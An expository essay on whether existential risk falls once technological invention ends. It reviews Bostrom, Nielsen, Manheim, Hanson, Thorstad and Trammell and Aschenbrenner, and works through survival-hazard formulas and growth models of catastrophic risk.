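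The argument also assumes that antidotes are cheap and that people use them. A reader objected that discovering a danger and its antidote together does not make anyone safe, since a weapon might need to be used only once, while some protections have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok replied that relative costs matter: if a virus costs its maker five dollars per infection, a vaccine at a dollar a dose might be enough. One could define an antidote as something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even if both appeared at the same moment. Antidotes would then protect people by definition, but it would be much harder to believe that every danger has one.

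A stronger reply is that far more people want to survive than want to destroy civilization, and together they have far more money. Spending a dollar on every person on Earth would cost about eight billion dollars, less than a hundredth of one percent of what the world produces in a year. If a cheap product can stop a danger, a technologically mature civilization could probably afford it. How often attackers would keep an advantage that money could not overcome is a separate question.

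### Shulman, Ord and Bostrom on lasting safety

Other writers who expect risk to fall rely less on the end of invention. The essay *The discount rate is not zero* argues that risk will stay high because old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and the barriers to using them keep falling. It estimates that humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years. An end to invention would stop new threats from appearing and probably stop the barriers from falling, but the old threats would remain. One reader added that lingering threats can grow with the number of people able to cause a disaster. A level of risk that is acceptable with ten maximum-security biological laboratories might not be acceptable with a hundred.

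Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and catastrophic risk, argued in a September 2022 reply to the essay that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilization survives that long. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces his seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization would stop biological threats, and neutral countries could live through a nuclear winter. Local production would make economies easier to rebuild, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. AI systems that reliably do what people intend would block those that do not. Advanced technology would also make stable policies possible, such as having AI police enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

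Shulman thought it more than 50 percent likely that civilization would reach a robust state of this kind, and put the risk after that at around one in a million per century. Most of his reasons are remedies for particular dangers, and none assumes that the list of dangers is complete. He comes closest to an argument from maturity in a reply to a reader of *The discount rate is not zero* who doubted that well-behaved AI could fend off rogue AI 99.9 percent of the time. Shulman replied that a rogue system is dangerous today because it has plenty of room to grow. Once trillions of trustworthy AI systems were using the available energy, a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered and have nothing left to expand into. This defense works by using up the resources a rogue AI needs, and wouldn't obviously work against a pathogen that spreads through human bodies.

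The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that "there may just be a limited stock of novel anthropogenic risks", for example because technology reaches a ceiling (quoted in *What is existential security*). He offers this as one additional reason why risk might decline without ever-increasing effort, after describing institutions and habits of caution that would reduce risk for many centuries. He again emphasizes caution in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), where he describes lasting safety as having the wisdom to be slow and careful with new technologies. People would need that wisdom only if new technologies were still arriving. While discussing natural risks, he also says he sees no particular sign that people are running out of new threats to find.

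In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes life at technological maturity at length but does not explain why such a world would be safe. He asks the reader to suppose that people have developed superintelligence safely and governed it well, and then considers what they would do with their time.

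## Why attack could keep its advantage after invention stops

Bostrom's 2019 paper is less reassuring than *Deep Utopia* because it allows for weapons that keep their advantage even at technological maturity. Delaying such a weapon gains time, but if nothing anyone could ever build would stop it, people will be no safer when the weapon arrives.

Such a vulnerability would remain after discovery ended, and could become permanent. Suppose the cheapest possible attack on a city costs $10,000 and the cheapest possible way to prevent one costs $1 billion. While people are still inventing, they may find a better defense. In a mature civilization, both prices are already about as low as they can go, so neither side has much reason to expect a better method. The offense-defense balance, meaning how cheaply and reliably an attacker can do harm compared with what it costs a defender to prevent it,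 would stay roughly where it was when invention stopped. After that, only things like wealth, laws and the number of willing attackers could change the outcome.

There are several reasons to think the balance might end up on the attacker's side, and none of them is conclusive.

### Destroying is easier than building

The bricks, pipes and wires of a city work in only a few of their possible arrangements, so almost any large disturbance makes the city worse. No invention will change this. The energy needed to destroy a city is also cheap. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. At that price, the Hiroshima bomb released less than a million dollars' worth of energy. One large American bomb, the B83, cost about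 $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money, including research and testing. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium protects cities far more than the price of energy does.

However, an attacker has to get past a target's protection before destroying it, and protecting a target sometimes takes far less effort than breaking through. Adding one digit to a numerical password takes the owner almost no effort and gives an attacker ten times as many combinations to try, but nobody knows of a similarly easy way to protect lungs or buildings. A mature civilization could also keep copies of anything that consists of information and quickly rebuild much of the rest, though rebuilding a city would not bring back the people who died there.

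### Covering every target

Defenders have to protect everything that matters, while an attacker can choose the weakest point. If a thousand cities each need their own shield, each shield has to cost less than a thousandth as much as an attack for the defenders to spend less than a single attacker. Defenders are usually much richer than attackers, but needing a thousand shields offsets much of that advantage.

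Defenders can avoid much of the expense of shielding every target by guarding something that every attacker needs. Only a few plants in the world enrich uranium, so governments can send inspectors to watch them and leave most cities unshielded. Bostrom calls this kind of restriction a great way to reduce some threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in his hypothetical "easy nukes" scenario.

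An attacker may also have many chances to fail. Suppose a plot requires ten steps and the police have a 20 percent chance of noticing each one. The plot then goes unnoticed about 11 percent of the time. With five steps, the figure rises to 33 percent, and with one step, to 80 percent. Attackers therefore benefit when a plot takes fewer steps. Better tools tend to reduce the number of steps because they do more of the work, and a technologically mature civilization would have the best tools possible.

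A single gap in the defenses also matters less if the damage stays local. Bostrom observes that even with "easy nukes", one person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and take them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The danger is that hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating. One gap is enough to devastate civilization only if the harm spreads by itself, as a pathogen does.

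### When one person is enough

If a single attack can devastate civilization, the risk depends heavily on how many people are able to carry it out. Suppose a million people could release a pathogen that destructive, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With ten million people, it is more than 99.99 percent.

Bostrom doubts that shrinking the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization, would help much. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as "easy nukes", by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the residual is 10,000 people, and the number required is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the residual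 to 5,000 saves civilization only if the technology requires between 5,000 and 10,000 attackers, which is about 7.5 percent of the range on a logarithmic scale. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual a hundredfold.

Ćirković (2024), who proposed mapping possible technologies in advance, puts more hope in changing people's circumstances. He wants governments to give extra priority to preventing totalitarianism, partly because he expects this to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He also worries that more surveillance and policing, even if well-intentioned, could radicalize more people. If he is right, the residual depends partly on politics, and Bostrom's remedy could enlarge it. By Bostrom's arithmetic, though, a political improvement would have to be enormous to make much difference by itself. It would help more if only a few specialists could use the technology, because even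 a modest reduction in the residual might then leave nobody both able and willing to cause a catastrophe.

### Attacks that outrun the response

Bostrom warns that civilization might have only hours or days to bring a vulnerability under control after learning of it. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction. International agreements can take decades, and a reliable surveillance system would take years to build.

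The end of invention would largely solve the problem of having too little time to prepare for new threats, because a civilization that knew all its threats could prepare for them at leisure. But some attacks would still happen too fast to stop once they began. A nuclear explosion releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, so defenders have to act while somebody is still preparing the bomb. Bostrom says their ability to do so depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent activity. Even unlimited time to develop defenses wouldn't guarantee that these conditions favor defenders. For example, a weapon that took ten minutes to assemble from kitchen equipment would still take ten minutes, however long the civilization had spent developing defenses.

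Slower attacks leave more room for defense. If cases of a disease double every three days, a response that begins after 30 days faces about a thousand cases, and one that begins after 60 days faces about a million. A mature civilization could presumably detect the disease much sooner than people can today. It could also use defenses that work even if nobody knows an attack has begun, such as air filters in buildings.

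### New attacks from known parts

Defenders can prepare for every threat only if they know what the threats are, and nobody could examine every combination of existing technologies. Some combinations are dangerous even when their parts are old or harmless.

By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because their missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines that someone had found an easy way to track submarines. Tracking is harmless by itself, but combined with existing missiles it could have let one side destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said that American forces did know, for a time, where the Soviet submarines were. Even defensive measures can help an attacker. Enough missiles in hardened silos could guarantee one side's ability to retaliate, but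 they could also threaten the other side with a first strike.

Defenders can make new combinations too. The Soviet Union put missiles on trucks in 1985, which made them harder to target. Some defenses also work without knowledge of the specific threat. An air filter that removes particles of a given size will remove a newly designed pathogen of that size as well as an old one. Nobody could list all the combinations, but that is mainly a problem for attacks that require a specific countermeasure.

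Nielsen suspects that people will never discover most possible technologies, however much intelligence and computing power they apply. If so, some dangerous devices would stay unknown forever, but so would some defenses.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen's notes are mostly about whether there could be "recipes for ruin", which he defines as simple, easily executed instructions that governments could hardly control and that would do immense damage, up to ending humanity. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be one. Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the extinction of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition.

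He presents this as a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, with a continuum of positions between them. As worded, both could be true, because Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, which can fall far short of extinction, while Nielsen's concerns extinction. Both would hold, for example, if a civilization was bound to suffer terrible disasters but always recovered.

Recipes for ruin may seem far-fetched, as the atomic bomb once did. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry. Nobody would expect two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, to destroy a city when brought together quickly, unless they knew a good deal of modern physics.

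Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show that a whole civilization could make the same mistake. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and have no reason to think fire is possible. Then a chemist produces a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns through its coating, hot enough to take oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads from grain to grain across the planet. The inhabitants had been safe only because they didn't know the chemistry. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the details, but magnesium does burn in carbon dioxide, and the example is meant only to show that a catastrophe can be easy to cause and almost impossible to suspect.

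Something so destructive could be easy to make even if it has never arisen by accident. People have argued the opposite about ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. They reason that because the oceans are still liquid after billions of years, perhaps no such ice is possible. Nielsen considers the argument reasonable in some respects. But water molecules have so many possible arrangements that only an infinitesimal fraction have occurred by chance, and somebody who understood water well could search the arrangements most likely to be dangerous.

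Nuclear physics shows how large the difference can be. In more than four billion years, the Earth's geology is known to have produced nuclear reactors in one region, in what is now Gabon, but no atomic bomb. People built one less than seven years after discovering fission. The argument from chance is much stronger for events that have already happened many times in nature, such as some high-energy particle collisions.

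A long, competent search that found no recipes for ruin would be better evidence of safety than any length of natural history, but carrying it out would be reckless. Nielsen describes the attraction scientists feel to such puzzles and says they should resist it. Following his advice would make a civilization safer but leave it with less evidence of its safety.

### Dangers that depend on the surroundings

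Nielsen now thinks that whether recipes for ruin exist also depends on contingent facts about the world. He at first thought that physical law and a civilization's level of technology determined this. A virus may cause a pandemic in one population and hardly affect another that has the right antibodies. Fire is less dangerous where people have fireproof materials, fire engines and building codes.

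New dangers can appear even after invention stops, because the world keeps changing. The early Earth could not have had a forest fire, because it had neither forests nor enough oxygen. Living things supplied both, and forest fires became possible without any change in the laws of chemistry. More recently, after health workers eradicated smallpox, countries stopped vaccinating the public against it, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. The same virus would now spread much more easily than it would have fifty years ago, without anyone having invented anything new.

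A mature civilization might have every basic capability there is and still create vulnerabilities that its ancestors never faced, because it could change its surroundings far more than people can now. Giving another planet a breathable atmosphere, for example, would also make fires possible there. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests genetic improvements to the immune system as protection against engineered pandemics, but these could create a new weakness if everyone received the same version and it had a flaw.

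A technologically mature civilization would also know far more than people do now about the consequences of changing its surroundings. It could test changes in one place first, make them slowly and leave alone anything it did not understand. It could also use changes to close vulnerabilities, as vaccination does. But it would have to keep checking for new vulnerabilities as long as its surroundings kept changing, including in ways nobody chose, such as the gradual loss of immunity to a disease that no longer circulates.

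In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against in any environment and with any other technology. A cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers it implausible. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it. Suppression would come too late for a mature civilization that had already made the discovery. The danger from other recipes depends on circumstances, including whether a defense, such as an effective missile shield, came first.

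### Fragility without an attacker

Civilization might also become vulnerable through inventions that are each harmless on their own. Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that people keep building systems that depend on one another, and that this network of systems becomes easier to break as it grows. In terms of Bostrom's urn, white and gray balls could be enough to destroy civilization. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

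The simplest version of the argument is a calculation. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails that year is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, a system of 10 parts fails in about 10 percent of years, and a system of 100 parts in 63 percent.

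Real systems have backups, but their failures are often connected. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could borrow one from a neighbor. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and software on distant servers, and if the servers fail, the neighbors lose them too. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

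Manheim gives several reasons why people might not correct this in time. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it spends less on preventing failures than would be best for everyone who depends on it. Moderate spending on safety may make matters worse, because failures become rare enough for people to build much more complicated systems before anything goes badly wrong. By then they may be unable to return to the older systems, because the machines have been scrapped and the workers who understood them have retired.

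The hypothesis as stated no longer applies once technology stops changing, because it is about development that never ends. Maturity would also cast doubt on two of the assumptions that Manheim says the hypothesis depends on. One is that resources never become abundant enough to make robustness easy to achieve, but a mature civilization would be about as productive as possible. The other is that failures are hard to foresee. Engineers who had run the same systems for a thousand years would have seen most of the ways they can fail.

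Some of the fragility could still survive. Manheim notes that competition might absorb the extra wealth. Companies don't need new inventions to close a spare factory or switch to the cheapest supplier, so they could keep making the economy more efficient and less robust. People would learn little from a thousand years of experience about a failure that happens once in ten thousand years, and hardly anyone would remember how to live without the systems they depended on. The steady increase in fragility that Manheim predicts would probably slow or stop, but civilization could remain as fragile as it had become.

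Better design might reduce this kind of risk, but policing would not, because nobody has to intend any harm. Manheim contrasts engineered systems with ecosystems, in which several different species can do the same job. Engineers usually install backups that are nearly identical to the original, so one flaw can disable them all. A civilization that paid for different kinds of backup would also be harder to attack, since breaking one part would no longer bring down the whole system.

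### Hanson's demand for evidence

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups have become steadily more destructive as technology improved, as attackers' many advantages would suggest, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found that it rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a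 weapon cost to build.

Hanson's point is a fair reply to people who say the trend is already under way, but Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't require a trend. If "easy nukes" had been possible, a chart of the damage done by small groups would have looked normal until 1933. Hanson's point is stronger against the general asymmetries. Destroying has always been easier than building, and defenders have always had more than one target to cover, so if these facts alone gave attackers a decisive advantage, it should probably have shown up by now. Nielsen accepts that people have become safer over the past four centuries even as technology has given individuals more power, and says that a common explanation is better cooperation, norms and institutions. He still expects people to discover recipes for ruin eventually if research continues under present institutions.

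Hanson also criticizes how Bostrom uses extreme cases to argue for stronger government. He fears that policies based on very unlikely disasters will be bad, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and they are hard to weigh against each other. Bostrom says little about the dangers of surveillance and global government because he considers them well known already. Hanson replies that scholars who look for unnoticed benefits of governance should also look for unnoticed harms.

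Data about the past may never settle the disagreement. Nielsen points out that the vulnerable world hypothesis concerns all possible future technologies, so nobody can test it in the usual way. Inventing a cheap device that killed everyone would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He thinks people therefore rely on intuitions from their own training, and that physicists and chemists, who have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, tend to take the danger more seriously than economists do. Ćirković proposes his map of possible technologies partly to give researchers better grounds for judging the hypothesis. If Nielsen is right about contingent facts, the map would have to include a civilization's surroundings as well as its inventions, and researchers would have to redraw it whenever those surroundings changed.

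## How far risk must fall for lasting survival

Defenses that stop almost every attack still leave a small risk each year, and over a long enough future a small yearly risk adds up to near-certain disaster. How long a civilization can expect to last depends on how low the risk falls and on whether it keeps falling.

### The survival formula

Suppose the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far, is 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the hazard varies, the chance of surviving is the product of the chances for each year. For a small hazard h, the chance of getting through one year, 1 − h, is very close to e^(−h), and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. With shorter and shorter periods in place of years, the approximation becomes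 exact. The chance of surviving forever is therefore

e^(−X)

where X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. If X is finite, the chance is above zero. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, so it can exceed 1, unlike a probability. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

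Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the formula to human-caused existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. These are much worse than Bostrom's "devastation", from which a civilization might recover. They leave out natural disasters, so a civilization that survives "forever" in their sense would still eventually succumb to a natural disaster. They cite Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

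### Four ways the hazard might change

Suppose the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, the present rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The table shows what follows if the hazard stays constant or declines in one of three ways. In the last two rows, t is measured in years and equals 100 today, so that every row starts from the same hazard.

| Hazard per year | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
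|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | Infinite | 37% | Practically zero | Zero |
| Halves every century | 0.144 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Falls as 1/t | Infinite | 79% | 40% | Zero |
| Falls as 1/t² | 0.1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |

When the hazard halves every century, the first century adds about 0.072 to the cumulative risk, the second adds half as much, and so on. The total is the same as if the hazard stayed at today's level for 144 years and then fell to zero.

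The 1/t curve also falls toward zero, but too slowly for lasting survival. It adds 0.23 to the cumulative risk between t = 100 and t = 1,000, and another 0.23 with every further tenfold increase in t, so the total grows without limit. On the 1/t² curve, each tenfold increase adds only a tenth as much as the one before.

For a positive chance of lasting forever, risk must fall slightly faster than 1/t. Eubanks (2008) shows in *Survival Strategies* that 1/t raised to any power greater than 1 is enough, but the chance may be very small. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and then falls as 1/t^1.01, with t now counting years from the start, the cumulative risk equals about a hundred years at the initial rate, and the chance of surviving forever is 37 percent. With an exponent of 1.001, it is about 0.005 percent.

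### A long but finite future

Most people who hope for a long future would be content with a finite one. Over a finite period, the size of the cumulative risk matters more than whether it would eventually become infinite. A hazard of one in ten million a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 100 over a billion years, so the chance of surviving that long is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, a civilization would have to keep its average hazard below about one in 1.4 billion a year.

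Carl Shulman estimates that a robust future civilization would face a risk of around one in a million per century, which is ten times lower than one in ten million a year. At that constant rate, it would have a 90 percent chance of surviving ten million years and a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred million, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a billion. On the 1/t curve, which starts at 0.1 percent a year and makes eventual catastrophe certain, the chance of surviving a billion years is about 20 percent. A hazard that keeps falling can therefore be much safer over a billion years than a constant one, even if it starts far higher.

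### Why faster progress can be safer

The first model in *Existential Risk and Growth* contains only state risk, so the hazard depends entirely on the level of technology, A, which grows without limit. A given level may include both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases, so the hazard may rise or fall as technology advances.

One can find the cumulative risk by multiplying the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there and adding up the results. Suppose a civilization faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for a century, then 0.3 percent for a century, then 0.05 percent for a century, and is practically safe after that. The cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the chance of survival is 64 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts fifty years, the cumulative risk is half as large,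 and the chance of survival is 80 percent. The worst stage would end a hundred years sooner, but it would also begin fifty years sooner, so people living through the change might think it had made the world more dangerous.

If the cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because the chance of lasting forever is zero either way. A permanent acceleration may make the total finite. Faster progress therefore cannot lower the chance of lasting forever in this model, but it can bring a catastrophe forward. A primitive civilization with a hazard of one in a million a year would last a million years on average, and rapid progress toward a permanently more dangerous state could greatly shorten that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise this possibility when discussing a later model.

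Stopping at a dangerous level of technology is fatal, because the hazard then stays the same forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

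These results give no reason to expect the hazard to fall as technology advances. They also assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard is proportional to A × s, where s falls as 1/(1 + t)² as safety measures improve, however fast other technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5 and the cumulative risk is finite. With t in centuries and a starting hazard of 10 percent a century, the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard falls only as 1/(1 + t)^0.5, and catastrophe is eventually certain because safety measures don't keep up with the faster progress. This might happen if weapons came from rapid research while defenses depended on slow trials or treaties.

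### How wealth could lower the risk

The second model in the paper gives a reason for the hazard to fall, which is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Here A is the most that people could consume if they sacrificed nothing, and x is the fraction they actually consume. They give up the rest by spending it on protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is

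δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k, α and β are constants. (This α and β have nothing to do with the research productivity equation fitted by Bloom and colleagues.)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner impose three conditions on the exponents:

- α is greater than zero. New technology raises the hazard unless people respond by sacrificing more, so the model grants pessimists their main premise.
- β is greater than α. People can then lower the hazard without becoming poorer, by keeping their consumption constant and putting all the gains from progress into safety. For example, if α is 1 and β is 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard, but halving x divides it by four, so overall it falls by half.
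- β is greater than 1. The first sacrifices do the most good, and later ones do less.

If β were no greater than α, the hazard could never fall unless consumption did, and survival would require consumption to shrink toward nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilization. Their evidence on β's size comes from Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who estimated that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Cutting the risk by about 5 percent for less than a tenth of one percent of the world's consumption implies that β is at least 87. The estimate concerns only the first small sacrifices, so it is little evidence of whether β would stay that high as people gave up more consumption.

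A planner chooses x at each moment, weighing consumption now against the chance of losing the future, and may care much less about later generations than about the present one. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much to them that the planner sacrifices none of it, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives become more valuable, so the planner eventually starts to sacrifice consumption, and sacrifices more over time. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve some economists use to describe pollution as countries get richer.

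Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on a number, γ, that measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2^γ. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t, which is just too slow. Only if γ is greater than 1 does the hazard eventually fall exponentially, at the rate

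g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Civilization then has a positive chance of surviving forever.

The threshold is at 1 because even unlimited consumption has a finite benefit when γ is greater than 1. The planner gives up consumption to reduce risk until the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption equals the loss from the extra risk. Above the threshold, that benefit shrinks toward zero as people get richer, while the value of the future approaches a fixed amount, so the planner tolerates less and less risk. Below the threshold, both grow at the same rate, so the planner has no reason to keep reducing the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a value of γ above 1.

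In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines, eventually by 0.4 percent a year. From today, the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points by removing ten years of exposure.

This future requires very large sacrifices. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year but actual consumption by only 0.8 percent. After three centuries at those rates, people would consume about 3 percent of what they could. They would still be much richer than people today because the economy would be so much larger, but they would have to resist the temptation to consume the other 97 percent.

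Danger could also weaken the motive for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, because they are less likely to reach it, and that this makes long-term investments in safety less attractive. If so, a civilization in great danger might spend less on prevention than its wealth would suggest.

### Thorstad's objection

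Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, criticizes the belief that humanity is living through a short dangerous period, after which risk will drop to a low level. His main concern is how valuable it is to reduce existential risk now, which he shows depends heavily on whether this belief is true.

He begins with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries. If r is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries, and if r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century in either case. When r is higher, removing a tenth of it prevents more risk but protects a less valuable future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

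Prevention can be much more valuable if the danger is temporary. The next table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and lower afterward.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
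| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Anyone who thinks that risk is high today and that preventing catastrophe is overwhelmingly important therefore needs risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad finds little argument that it will. People usually say that risk is high because new technologies are destructive, but future technologies will probably be more powerful, which suggests that risk will rise. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he replies that familiar improvements would not be enough. For example, a united world government would consider everyone's safety instead of one nation's. Compared with the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population, it would treat preventing extinction as at most twenty times as important, but risk has to fall by a much larger factor.

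Thorstad considers the argument from wealth the best one available, but he has several objections to the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. In that version, risk increased with consumption. This makes sense for climate change, but the dangers of engineered pathogens and advanced AI come mainly from technology, and people could not remove them just by consuming less. New safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them toward it, and Toby Ord, among others, thinks that even researching such systems would be a bad idea. Finally, the draft assumed that societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety. But each country would prefer to let others pay to prevent global disasters, and politicians rarely look beyond the next election.

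Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have largely asserted the coming drop in risk "without strong defense", and they designed the 2024 model partly to supply one. In a note, they say they believe this model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It answers his first objection, since the hazard now rises with technology itself. The objection about asteroids still has some force, because it casts doubt on the condition that β is greater than α. The model shows what would follow if safety measures worked that well against every future technology, but it does not explain why they should.

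The objection about politics is also unresolved. Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this view and accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their conclusions, but they reply that only a severe and lasting policy failure would outweigh the benefits of growth. Yet it is not hard to imagine governments consistently neglecting global risks, and such a world would resemble the counterexample in which technology advances faster than safety measures.

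Thorstad also leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, and several of Shulman's reasons for optimism depend on that argument. His paper therefore shows that three common arguments are weak, but does not establish that risk will stay high.

### When the danger comes from new discoveries

The argument for speed is much weaker if the danger comes from making discoveries. Economist Charles Jones's 2016 paper *Life and Growth* uses a "Russian roulette" model of this kind. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, every proportional improvement in technology carries the same risk, however quickly people make it.

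If each doubling of technology adds 0.005 to the cumulative risk, a hundred doublings add 0.5, and the chance of surviving them all is 61 percent. That chance is the same whether the doublings take 35 years or 3,500. If technology could double forever, the cumulative risk would be infinite and catastrophe would be certain, but people will face no further risk if they stop after a hundred doublings.

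Jones concludes that people may have good reason to stop developing technology. When γ is greater than 1, even unlimited consumption has a finite value, so at some level of wealth another improvement is no longer worth the risk of losing everything. A planner in his model therefore develops technology up to a certain level and then stops. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, summarizes a similar conclusion in his 2024 paper on AI and existential risk, that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. AI that lets people live longer is an exception, because longer lives offset some of the danger of death.

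*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth is not bad in itself in the fuller version of Jones's 2016 model. In that model, inventors can work on either ordinary technology or safety, and as people get richer, safety becomes the better use of inventors' time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider cases in which the speed of discovery does matter. Running several experiments at once might be more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from each result before starting the next. For instance, if the hazard rises with the square of the speed of development, progress that is ten times faster makes the hazard a hundred times higher for a tenth as long, so the cumulative risk is ten times higher.

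Safety measures may offset some of this. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at ten laboratories as effectively as at one, so monitoring costs less if the experiments run at the same time and finish sooner. But each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment, so running the experiments together does not save money on equipment.

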